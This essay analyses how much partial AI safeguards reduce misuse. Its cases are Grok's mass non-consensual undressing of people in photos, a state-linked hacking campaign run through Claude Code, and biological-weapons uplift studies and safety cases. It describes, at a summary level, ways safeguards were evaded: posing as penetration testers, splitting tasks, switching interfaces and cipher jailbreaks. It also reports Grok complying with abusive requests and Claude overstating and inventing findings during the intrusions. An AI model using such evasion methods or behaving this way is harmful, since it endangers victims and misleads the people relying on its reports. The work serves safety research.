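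The lag also disappears if one company with a model near the frontier neglects its safeguards. In July 2026, attackers interested in chemical weapons could find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $102 instead of waiting for an open-weight model to catch up with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safeguards therefore denied them only the capabilities that Claude had and Grok lacked.

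## Sexualized images from Grok and the case of casual abuse

Displacement weakens a safeguard least when the people it stops give up easily. The best-documented misuse by such people began on X in late December 2025, when users had the Grok chatbot undress women and children in ordinary photographs. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X and is listed as SpaceXAI on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Grok was the cheapest of the four models on that leaderboard to break, but these users rarely needed a jailbreak because Grok did what they asked.

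### What the tool allowed and how many used it

Around December 29, Musk announced that X users could edit pictures with Grok, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). The judgment came in a case brought by Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse. A user only had to reply to somebody's photo, tag Grok's account and describe the change. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, where the person in it could see it. The feature was free, with daily limits, and people could also use Grok through a separate app and website.

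Use of Grok rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report for the New York Times that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

To estimate how many images were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual. They checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

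The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, instead took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, which scales up to about 3 million. This figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualized images that seemed to show children, from which CCDH estimated a total of 23,338. Because that estimate rests on only 101 images, chance alone could put it off by a fifth in either direction.

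Neither estimate shows how many of the people had consented. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total probably includes some users who, like Musk, made jokes about themselves. But the order of magnitude looks right. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people). She found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January, compared with about 8,300 an hour in the Times estimate.

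Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, but they were used on a much smaller scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. If those tools had been good substitutes for Grok, people who wanted such pictures would already have been using them. Most of Grok's users apparently wanted the pictures only when they were free and took one sentence to make, and people like that are the easiest to stop. Many of the Grok pictures were milder than a pornographic video, though, so the forum's count isn't fully comparable with Grok's.

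### The restrictions, in order

The first three dates in the table appear in the Amsterdam judgment. The date and scope of the last measure come from xAI's lawyers.

| January 2026 | Restriction | What still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stronger filters against sexualized images of children | Workarounds that users had already found by January 9 |
| 9 | Grok makes images in replies on X only for paying subscribers | The app and website, without payment |
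| 14 | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers | An edit button on X, the app and the website |
| 20 | A similar limit on Grok inside X and on its website, worldwide | Probably the app, which the lawyers did not list |

The Times dates the payment requirement to January 8, probably because of time zones. On January 14, X also said that where creating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear is illegal, it would block all users from doing so.

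Each restriction left gaps. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the payment requirement "pretty leaky". Matthews (2026) reports that a day after the January 14 announcement, the Washington Times could still edit pictures from a free account. The Guardian could still turn photos of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and post the results on X. Another reporter later found that Grok readily undressed men for free, and on the website without an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

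Users got through most of these gaps without clever prompts, by reaching the same model through a different interface, asking for a video instead of a picture, or choosing a man instead of a woman as the subject. The remedy is to apply the existing filter everywhere, which is much easier than building one that withstands an expert.

### How much of the fall the filter explains

The clearest before-and-after figures concern the payment requirement. Tenbarge's WIRED article, *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris*, reports from Oh's data that Grok was making over 7,700 sexualized images an hour two days before the change. It puts the rate at about the time of the change at more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. That is a fall of about 80%, but the comparison is rough because the two figures are labeled differently and the article doesn't say which hours the lower one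 covers.

Publicity and threats to punish users are unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. On January 3, X warned that it would permanently suspend people who used Grok to make illegal content and would work with the police, but Oh's hourly count was higher on January 7 than earlier that week. Users may also have been tiring of the novelty, but that would more likely have caused a gradual decline. The payment requirement is the best explanation for most of the drop.

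But a payment requirement blocks harmless and harmful requests alike, and by CCDH's estimate 35% of Grok's images were not sexualized. It works by adding a cost and removing anonymity. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, argues in *Grok'd* that subscribers are easier to trace and to keep out after a ban because they have to give billing details. Users can avoid this by paying with cryptocurrency, but the group thinks most casual users won't take the trouble.

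Oh's figures also leave out pictures people made privately on the app or website. If half of the missing 6,200 images an hour had moved there, the true fall would have been about 40%. Those users could no longer have Grok post the picture directly under the victim's photo, which was a large part of the humiliation, but they could still post it themselves.

The effect of the January 14 filter is harder to judge. Conger and colleagues wrote eight days later that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Reuters reporters also found that the account no longer produced sexualized images in the same numbers. Neither group published a count for the days after the filter, and the payment requirement was still in force, so we can't separate the filter's effect from the requirement's using these reports.

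Legal pressure probably affected X more than its users. X announced the filter after California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). X might not have built the filter without that pressure, but that isn't evidence of how well the filter worked.

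The best test of Grok itself is reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, after the last restriction in the table. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. The reporters don't say whether they used the app, which that restriction might not have covered.

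The reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. Skilled attackers can break such models, but the safeguards were enough to stop a person who simply asks, as most of Grok's users did. The Centre for Information Resilience notes that abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image tool has been far less visible. Filters don't fully explain the difference, because neither tool replies to strangers' photos on a social network, and people who wanted such pictures had an easier option in Grok.

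### What users do after a refusal

The case for a weak filter depends on whether the people it stops rephrase the request, give up, or go to another tool. There is little direct evidence on this from the Grok episode. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026), a review by a company that sells AI-detection software, reported on January 6 that X seemed to be limiting some prompts and that abuse continued, often in modified or indirect wording. This shows that some people rephrased their requests, but not what share of those refused did so.

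The fall after the payment requirement is indirect evidence that many casual users don't persist, but it doesn't show whether they stopped or moved to the free app. A demand for money may also discourage people more than a refusal does, because they can try again after a refusal without paying.

How the model refuses may matter too. Of the 24 requests that failed in the Reuters tests, only seven produced a message that the request was inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave a generic error, didn't respond, or showed a different, apparently invented person. Someone who sees an error message has good reason to try again. To measure such effects, a company would have to track the same accounts after a refusal, including on its other products.

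The Centre for Information Resilience collected 1,625 requests to Grok from one hour on January 7 and found that more than half used similar or repeated language. It concludes that X could have blocked much of the abuse by filtering common phrases. But the researchers found the requests by searching for keywords, which makes the wording look more uniform than it was. A phrase filter would probably catch fewer than half of all such requests, and fewer still once people learned to avoid the phrases.

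### Why the robustness view fits poorly

At 7,700 images an hour, a filter that blocked four in five requests would prevent about 6,200 images an hour, or nearly 150,000 a day. On the robustness view, this filter has failed, and so has one that blocks nothing. That view leaves out the number of images, which matters most for this kind of misuse because each image harms someone.

Adaptive attackers also matter less here than in other cases. Someone who gets around the filter adds one more offender, and the total rises sharply only if many others copy the method. If they post the results on X, the company can see them and block the method. A handful of very active accounts made a substantial share of the requests that the Centre for Information Resilience collected, so banning those accounts could have removed a good deal of the abuse without any improvement in the filter.

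### Where it still applies

Reducing the number of pictures doesn't help the people who still appear in them, and some pictures do much more harm than others. Tenbarge describes an account with over 180,000 followers that used Grok to remove the hijabs of three Muslim women and put the women in revealing dresses. X recorded more than 700,000 views of the result. The account was verified, which on X usually comes with a paid subscription, so the payment requirement would probably not have stopped its owner. If the most committed and popular abusers are the ones who pay, an 80% fall in the number of pictures would reduce harm by less than 80%.

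That picture would also have passed a filter that looks only for nudity or bikinis. In about 5% of the 500 Grok images WIRED reviewed, users had removed a woman's religious or cultural clothing or added such clothing to her.

Workarounds do spread. On January 9, analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience took 15 minutes to find two that people were using to make sexual images of children, five days after xAI strengthened its filters against such images. People without skill can also get help from those who have it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where some users ask for fake nudes of real people and others make them. One person who knows how to get past a filter can serve many who don't, but he still has to make each picture, whereas Grok made thousands an hour.

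The argument from volume is weakest for images of children, because no number of them is acceptable. xAI's lawyers were inconsistent on this point, telling the Amsterdam court that the new filters made such images impossible but also that a "100% guarantee" was technically impossible. xAI had not tested prompts that gave a child's age, because the law forbids it. The ban makes such filters hard to check, but it also left the company without evidence for its claim.

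On March 9, Offlimits got Grok to undress a man in a video with his photo and a plainly worded request. Three days earlier, xAI's lawyers had categorically denied that Grok still allowed intimate images of real people without their consent. On March 26 the judge prohibited xAI from generating sexual images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. According to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes*, xAI had argued that malicious users always find ways around safeguards. Determined users do, but that was a poor defense for a system that complied with a simple request.

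### The European ban

The European Union has since banned such tools through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends its AI Act. The ban applies from December 2, 2026, and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without consent. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, companies may not sell a system for that purpose, or any system without reasonable safety measures against it. The ban also applies to people who use an AI system to make such images at work or in business.

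The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote, calls the required protection "adequate technical safeguards". A company can presumably meet that requirement with a filter that an expert could still bypass, so the ban is closer to the view that defenses are useful if they make misuse harder. Grok as it worked in early January would have had trouble meeting the requirement. But many of the images users requested then were of people in bikinis or underwear. A picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so some of the most common images may fall outside the ban unless regulators or courts read it broadly.

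## A state-linked hacking campaign run through Claude

Most people who used Grok to undress strangers in photos would probably have given up if it had refused. State-backed hackers have staff, a budget and specific targets, so a refusal is unlikely to stop them. The best-known case of such a team using a commercial model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November.

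### What the operators did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

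The operators used Claude Code, which lets Claude run commands and programs on a computer. They built software that divided each break-in into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing stolen passwords, and gave the tasks to several copies of Claude. To get past Claude's refusal training, they claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses and kept each task small enough to look harmless by itself.

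In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours mapping a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes. In a shorter post of the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

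Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this on the pace and volume of requests to Claude, and it can't see what the operators did elsewhere, such as building their software or checking Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had a lot to check. The human share was therefore probably larger than the 10% to 20% the estimate implies.

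### How Anthropic caught them

Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. The company detected the campaign in mid-September because the activity was so sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for hacking and began building a system to detect such attacks earlier.

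In the two examples, Claude took between 3 and 10 hours to break in and empty a database, not counting the time spent moving through the network in between. In ten days, the attackers could therefore have used any account that Anthropic had not yet identified to finish several more thefts. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, who would keep it after Anthropic banned the Claude accounts. Anthropic's detection worked, but its response came after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

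### Missing evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed and complained mainly that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file names that other organizations can look for in their own records. CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, criticized the lack of transparency and called the techniques "all off-the-shelf things". A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value." According to BleepingComputer, the researcher Daniel Card called it "marketing guff", and Anthropic didn't answer the outlet's requests for technical details. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about how much of the work Claude had done.

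Anthropic may have given details privately to victims and authorities, but the critics are right that nobody else can check its account of the break-ins or its "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind them. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected its shorter post, which had claimed thousands of requests per second, to say that there were thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later report on other cases, includes internet addresses and domain names for some of them, so publishing such details is evidently possible.

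The complaint that the techniques were ordinary is less damaging, because Anthropic agrees that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools. It claims that Claude replaced a great deal of skilled labor. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) similarly describes attackers using AI to work faster at scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware. If so, Claude mainly saved GTG-1002 staff time. A perfect safeguard would have made the campaign slower and more expensive, but the government behind it could probably have paid for it anyway.

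### What the safeguards achieved

Claude's refusal training forced the operators to disguise what they were doing. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Claude refused or how long the operators took to find a cover story that worked, so the delay could have been an hour or a month.

The safeguards also shouldn't get credit for the 25 or so targets that the group failed to enter, because those organizations' own security or the passwords that Claude made up may have kept the group out. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the attempts its bans interrupted.

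On the robustness view, the safeguards failed, because Claude broke into real organizations for people it was trained to refuse. They partly succeeded on the cost-raising view, because the operators lost their accounts and their secrecy. Monitoring, not refusals alone, produced that result, and it worked because the operators needed Claude to perform a very large number of actions.

The state-backed group could have avoided that risk by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where no AI company would see what it was doing. Its choice of Claude suggests that the alternatives were noticeably worse for this work in 2025, or that it didn't expect Anthropic to detect it.

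### Why published cases can't give a failure rate

Companies can publish only the cases they catch, so their reports don't show how many they miss. A developer that exposes ten campaigns in a year has missed about one if its monitoring catches 90% of campaigns, and about 90 if it catches 10%.

Threat reports also leave out people who ask for help with a break-in, get a refusal and give up, although these cases are the safeguards' clearest successes. Companies choose which cases to describe, and Anthropic warns that those in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Readers therefore can't use these reports to work out how often safeguards fail or succeed.

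Detected campaigns probably also resemble what the monitoring is designed to catch. GTG-1002 was large and fast, while a patient group making a few requests a day might have escaped notice. Another operator used Claude for a daily Russian propaganda effort on a radio station in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic identified it only after outside investigators sent a tip.

A developer could estimate how often its monitoring fails by hiring testers to run realistic campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who do it. The share of campaigns that went unnoticed would be more useful than any number of case studies, though it would depend on how well the testers imitated real attackers.

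### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen who used Claude Code in place of programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of their requests, but others got through because the engineers hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. The safeguards probably slowed the group, but it is impossible to say by how much.

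A lone French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. He ran the month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use Claude at the company's expense. His requests were mixed in with the rightful owners', and his software switched between keys. Bans and identity checks do little against such a person, because the account belongs to somebody else and he can use another key when one stops working.

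OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later had it edit internal status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort also ran Chinese models on its own computers. The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned from the user's continued visits about an organization with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that more attackers were using several models.

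OpenAI also banned a scam network, very likely in Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month through a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Its members used ChatGPT to write advertising copy, translate and keep accounts, tasks that are hard to tell from ordinary office work. Some revealed what they were doing, for instance by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". The network used ChatGPT successfully until the ban.

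Google reported the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believes someone developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented that. Finding flaws before attackers exploit them protects people whichever model the attackers use.

### What a refused request is worth

An Iranian operator described in Anthropic's 2026 report used free accounts under 16 separate organizations to build spyware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests. Each refusal gave the developer a chance to notice him, though the rate is poor on the robustness view because he could ask again.

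A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let s be the share of an attacker's requests that get through, m the chance that a refused request leads staff to investigate and ban him, and k the number of answers he needs. After each refusal that nobody notices, he tries again. His chance of getting all k answers before a ban is

(s / (s + m(1 − s)))ᵏ

The table uses invented values, with 20 answers needed and a 2% chance that any one refusal leads to a ban.

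| Share of requests refused | Average refusals on the way to 20 answers, if nobody intervenes | Chance of getting all 20 before a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 4% |
| 50% | 20 | 67% |
| 10% | 2 | 96% |

In this model, even a filter that lets through one request in ten gets 96% of attackers banned before they finish. The protection disappears if attackers learn to phrase requests so that they are rarely refused. The Iranian operator did better when he split his work into small, innocent-looking tasks, and GTG-1002 used the same method. Disguising requests gets an attacker answers and also avoids the refusals that might expose him.

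The model also assumes staff can tell that all the refusals come from one person. If 180 refusals are spread evenly over 16 accounts, each account has only about 11, which may be too few for anyone to look into.

False positives also weaken the signal. Security professionals who test their clients' networks ask many of the same questions as criminals, and if the filter refuses them too, reviewers have far more innocent cases to read. If that cuts the chance of a ban from 2% to 0.2% per refusal, an attacker who faces the 90% filter finishes 70% of the time instead of 4%.

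In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Staff followed up on that one refusal and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that carried the traffic.

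### How much time persistent attackers lose

The operator of that service was back within days. He changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. On the pessimistic reading of these cases, a persistent attacker usually loses a few days and some accounts, and learns which requests to send elsewhere.

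Failed attempts can also teach the attacker more than they teach the developer. Anthropic describes an AI lab that wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Nearly all failed, but the lab then ran a larger operation with the few that worked. An organization with thousands of spare accounts can tolerate many refusals while it searches for tricks that work.

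Stronger safeguards sometimes make such organizations give up on a model. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable 5, then stopped because the safeguards were ruining the results. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A developer that protects its newest model but keeps selling a less protected one can therefore drive attackers from the first to the second.

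The pessimists are probably right that bans rarely delay a skilled group for long. But they overlook that an organization that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, fix the flaw and look for intruders, even if the hackers open new accounts the next morning. For GTG-1002, Anthropic's warnings to the affected organizations may have prevented more harm than its bans, although Anthropic doesn't say how many it warned or how quickly.

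This benefit lasts only while attackers have a reason to use monitored models. Other groups can also learn from every published case that a developer may be watching, and as open-weight models improve, they lose less by switching to one.

It also depends on the attacker needing many answers. With the 90% filter and the 2% chance of a ban, someone who needs 20 answers gets them all 4% of the time, while someone who needs one gets it 85% of the time.

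## Biological weapons and safeguards against rare catastrophes

The GTG-1002 hackers needed so many answers that Anthropic had time to notice them. Someone planning a biological attack might need far fewer, and one success could kill a great many people. Few want to attempt this and fewer are able to, but the possible damage is so great that the robustness view is usually considered strongest here.

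### Why stopping 99% may not reassure

A claim that a safeguard is 99% effective can mean that it blocks 99% of requests or that it stops 99% of the people who try to get past it. If each request independently has a 1% chance of getting through, a person who can keep trying has a 63% chance of getting through within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300.

If the claim refers to people, the 1% who get through are probably the most dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 novices each have one chance in 100,000 of carrying out an attack with a model's help, and that one trained biologist has one chance in 100. A safeguard that stops every novice but not the biologist would lower the chance of an attack only from about 1.1% to 1.0%.

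A weak safeguard can be valuable if it makes the most dangerous person slightly less likely to succeed. In the first section's example, lowering the biologist's chance of success from 1% to 0.9% does as much good as stopping all 99 novices.

Researchers could count Grok's images by the hour, but successful biological attacks are too rare to show whether safeguards have reduced their rate. If attacks happened once every 50 years on average, there would be an 82% chance of a decade without one. If safeguards halved that rate, the chance would be 90%. A decade without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguards worked, so developers have to estimate the risk from its parts.

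### A laboratory trial with novices

A safeguard can prevent only the harm that a model would add, so an estimate of its benefit starts with the model's uplift. The best evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

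The participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, but no instructions and no help from staff. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured roughly the help a user would get after bypassing them.

The models didn't help on the main outcome, which was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

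But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Their other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial, they estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could slightly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than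 double it.

The participants' experience partly explains why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos, unlike written answers, show how to handle cells. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and supplies, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors.

Language models help novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments had up to 13 hours to work. Those with models outscored experts on several tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. It also suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than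 novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Few people in the laboratory trial had much university training in biology.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, so the real task is harder. But models have improved since mid-2025, which makes the task easier.

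### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares these with other companies' thresholds and finds that OpenAI's "High" level covers much the same danger as CB-1.

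In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached CB-1. The laboratory trial, in which models gave novices only modest help, included models from the Opus 4 series. The precaution may therefore have been unnecessary for complete novices. However, the trial's wide range of uncertainty doesn't rule out a substantial benefit, and CB-1 also covers people who know more than the trial's participants did.

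Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models are more worrying. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, which it assessed together with Fable 5, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", reasoning that the model still couldn't replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

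These are a company's judgments of its own products, and the boundary between the thresholds is unclear. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's current policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Taken literally, the wording of CB-2 would already cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) notes that Anthropic already treats several models as having reached CB-1, so its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers.

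Once a developer accepts that a model has reached CB-1, the safeguards become its reason for thinking the release is safe. As in the first section, it then has to compare releasing the model with safeguards to not releasing it, or to releasing it without the biological abilities. Anthropic chose something close to the last option for Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked, making the model less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research; a filter that blocks nearly the whole subject doesn't have to tell the two apart.

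### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

Most developers want to answer some biology questions, so they need a way to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. Clymer and colleagues worked through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Their hypothetical developer proceeds in five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the path to causing large-scale harm.
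2. Testers try to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as an unrestricted model's). For each tester, the developer draws a curve of requests answered against time spent.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around account bans and identity checks. The developer adds that time whenever a tester would have lost an account.
4. Experts estimate the inputs to the first section's risk equation, and tests of the unrestricted model show how much faster it would make the work. The developer adds the evasion time from steps 2 and 3.
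5. The developer compares the resulting uplift with the limit.

The testers need to be better than a novice attacker at breaking safeguards and have a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of doing this, pay them bonuses for success, drop those who do much worse than the others, and make sure none of them own shares in the company. The developer would also buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price fell to what a novice might pay.

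Testing continues after release. If the estimated risk is on track to reach the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. It fits within the three-month delay in their simulation, but it is too long if a jailbreak would let someone cause a disaster within days.

### A worked example

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 16 novices start a project each year, and half of those still working give up every two months. The project takes ten months without the model and six with an unrestricted model. Evading the safeguards adds two months. Each novice who finishes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people.

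| Situation | Months needed | People who last that long | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | |
| Unrestricted model | 6 | 2 | 200 | 150 |
| Model with safeguards | 8 | 1 | 100 | 50 |

If the developer had set a limit of 60 added deaths a year, only the safeguarded model would have met it. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Added deaths, unrestricted | Added deaths, with safeguards |
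|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 50 |
| Evasion takes one month, not two | 150 | 91 |
| Anyone can download a universal jailbreak | 150 | 150 |
| Half of the people give up every year, not every two months | 233 | 110 |
| 160 people try each year, not 16 | 1,500 | 500 |
| An attack kills 10 million people, not 100,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

The estimate depends most on the damage from a successful attack. Experts could easily disagree about that damage by a factor of 100, and testing the safeguards would not resolve the disagreement. Those tests can move the safeguarded figure only between 0 and 150. If a developer spends thousands of hours measuring evasion time but relies on one expert's guess about damage, the resulting estimate is no more reliable than that guess.

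But the number of attempts and the damage change both columns by the same proportion, so the safeguards remove two-thirds of the added risk in the last two rows, as in the first. The method is therefore much better at comparing two sets of safeguards than at showing that the risk is below a limit. Developers can use it to decide where to spend money even if they don't trust the final number.

The safeguards do less against patient people. When half of those still trying give up each year, rather than every two months, the safeguards remove only about half of the added risk. Total expected deaths fall by just 11% or so, from 1,131 to 1,008, because many patient people would finish anyway.

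Displacement can distort this result, as it distorts the ratings of jailbreaks. If somebody releases an open-weight model that shortens the project to eight months, expected deaths without the developer's model rise from 50 to 100. The safeguarded model then adds no risk, even though total expected deaths are no lower than before.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can err on the side of caution. However, overly cautious estimates that "cry wolf" would burden companies for no benefit.

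It is harder to fix the assumption that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one path. Anthropic has said that an unrestricted Mythos 5 could also help well-resourced attackers, so a safety case limited to novices would leave out part of the danger. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a formula that multiplies the probability of each of several routes to an attack by its harm, then adds the results. This is more complete but requires even more guesses.

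### What a successful attacker gets

Under the safety case, a jailbreak that produces bad answers doesn't count as a success, because graders compare each answer with an unrestricted model's. The loss of up to 92% that Gleave cited comes from *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Only an expert can judge a weapon recipe, so the researchers trained or instructed models to refuse questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They also reworded math problems to sound sinister, for example asking about bombs instead of apples. Then they attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers.

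They defined the jailbreak tax as

Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without refusals

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak removes, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. One jailbreak that rewrites the question cut a Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 94% to about 8%. Another, which shows the model many examples of compliance, barely reduced accuracy. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how good the resulting answers were.

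An attacker who can compare jailbreaks will choose one with a low jailbreak tax, so the average tax matters only for people who use the first one they find. A novice may not be able to compare jailbreaks on questions about pathogens, because he can't tell a good answer from a bad one, but he could test each jailbreak on harmless questions to which he knows the answers, as the researchers did.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger models about as much as that of smaller ones. Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found otherwise with newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports their tests of 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five sets of mainly biological questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time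 to think, lost 7.7%. Many of these jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding.

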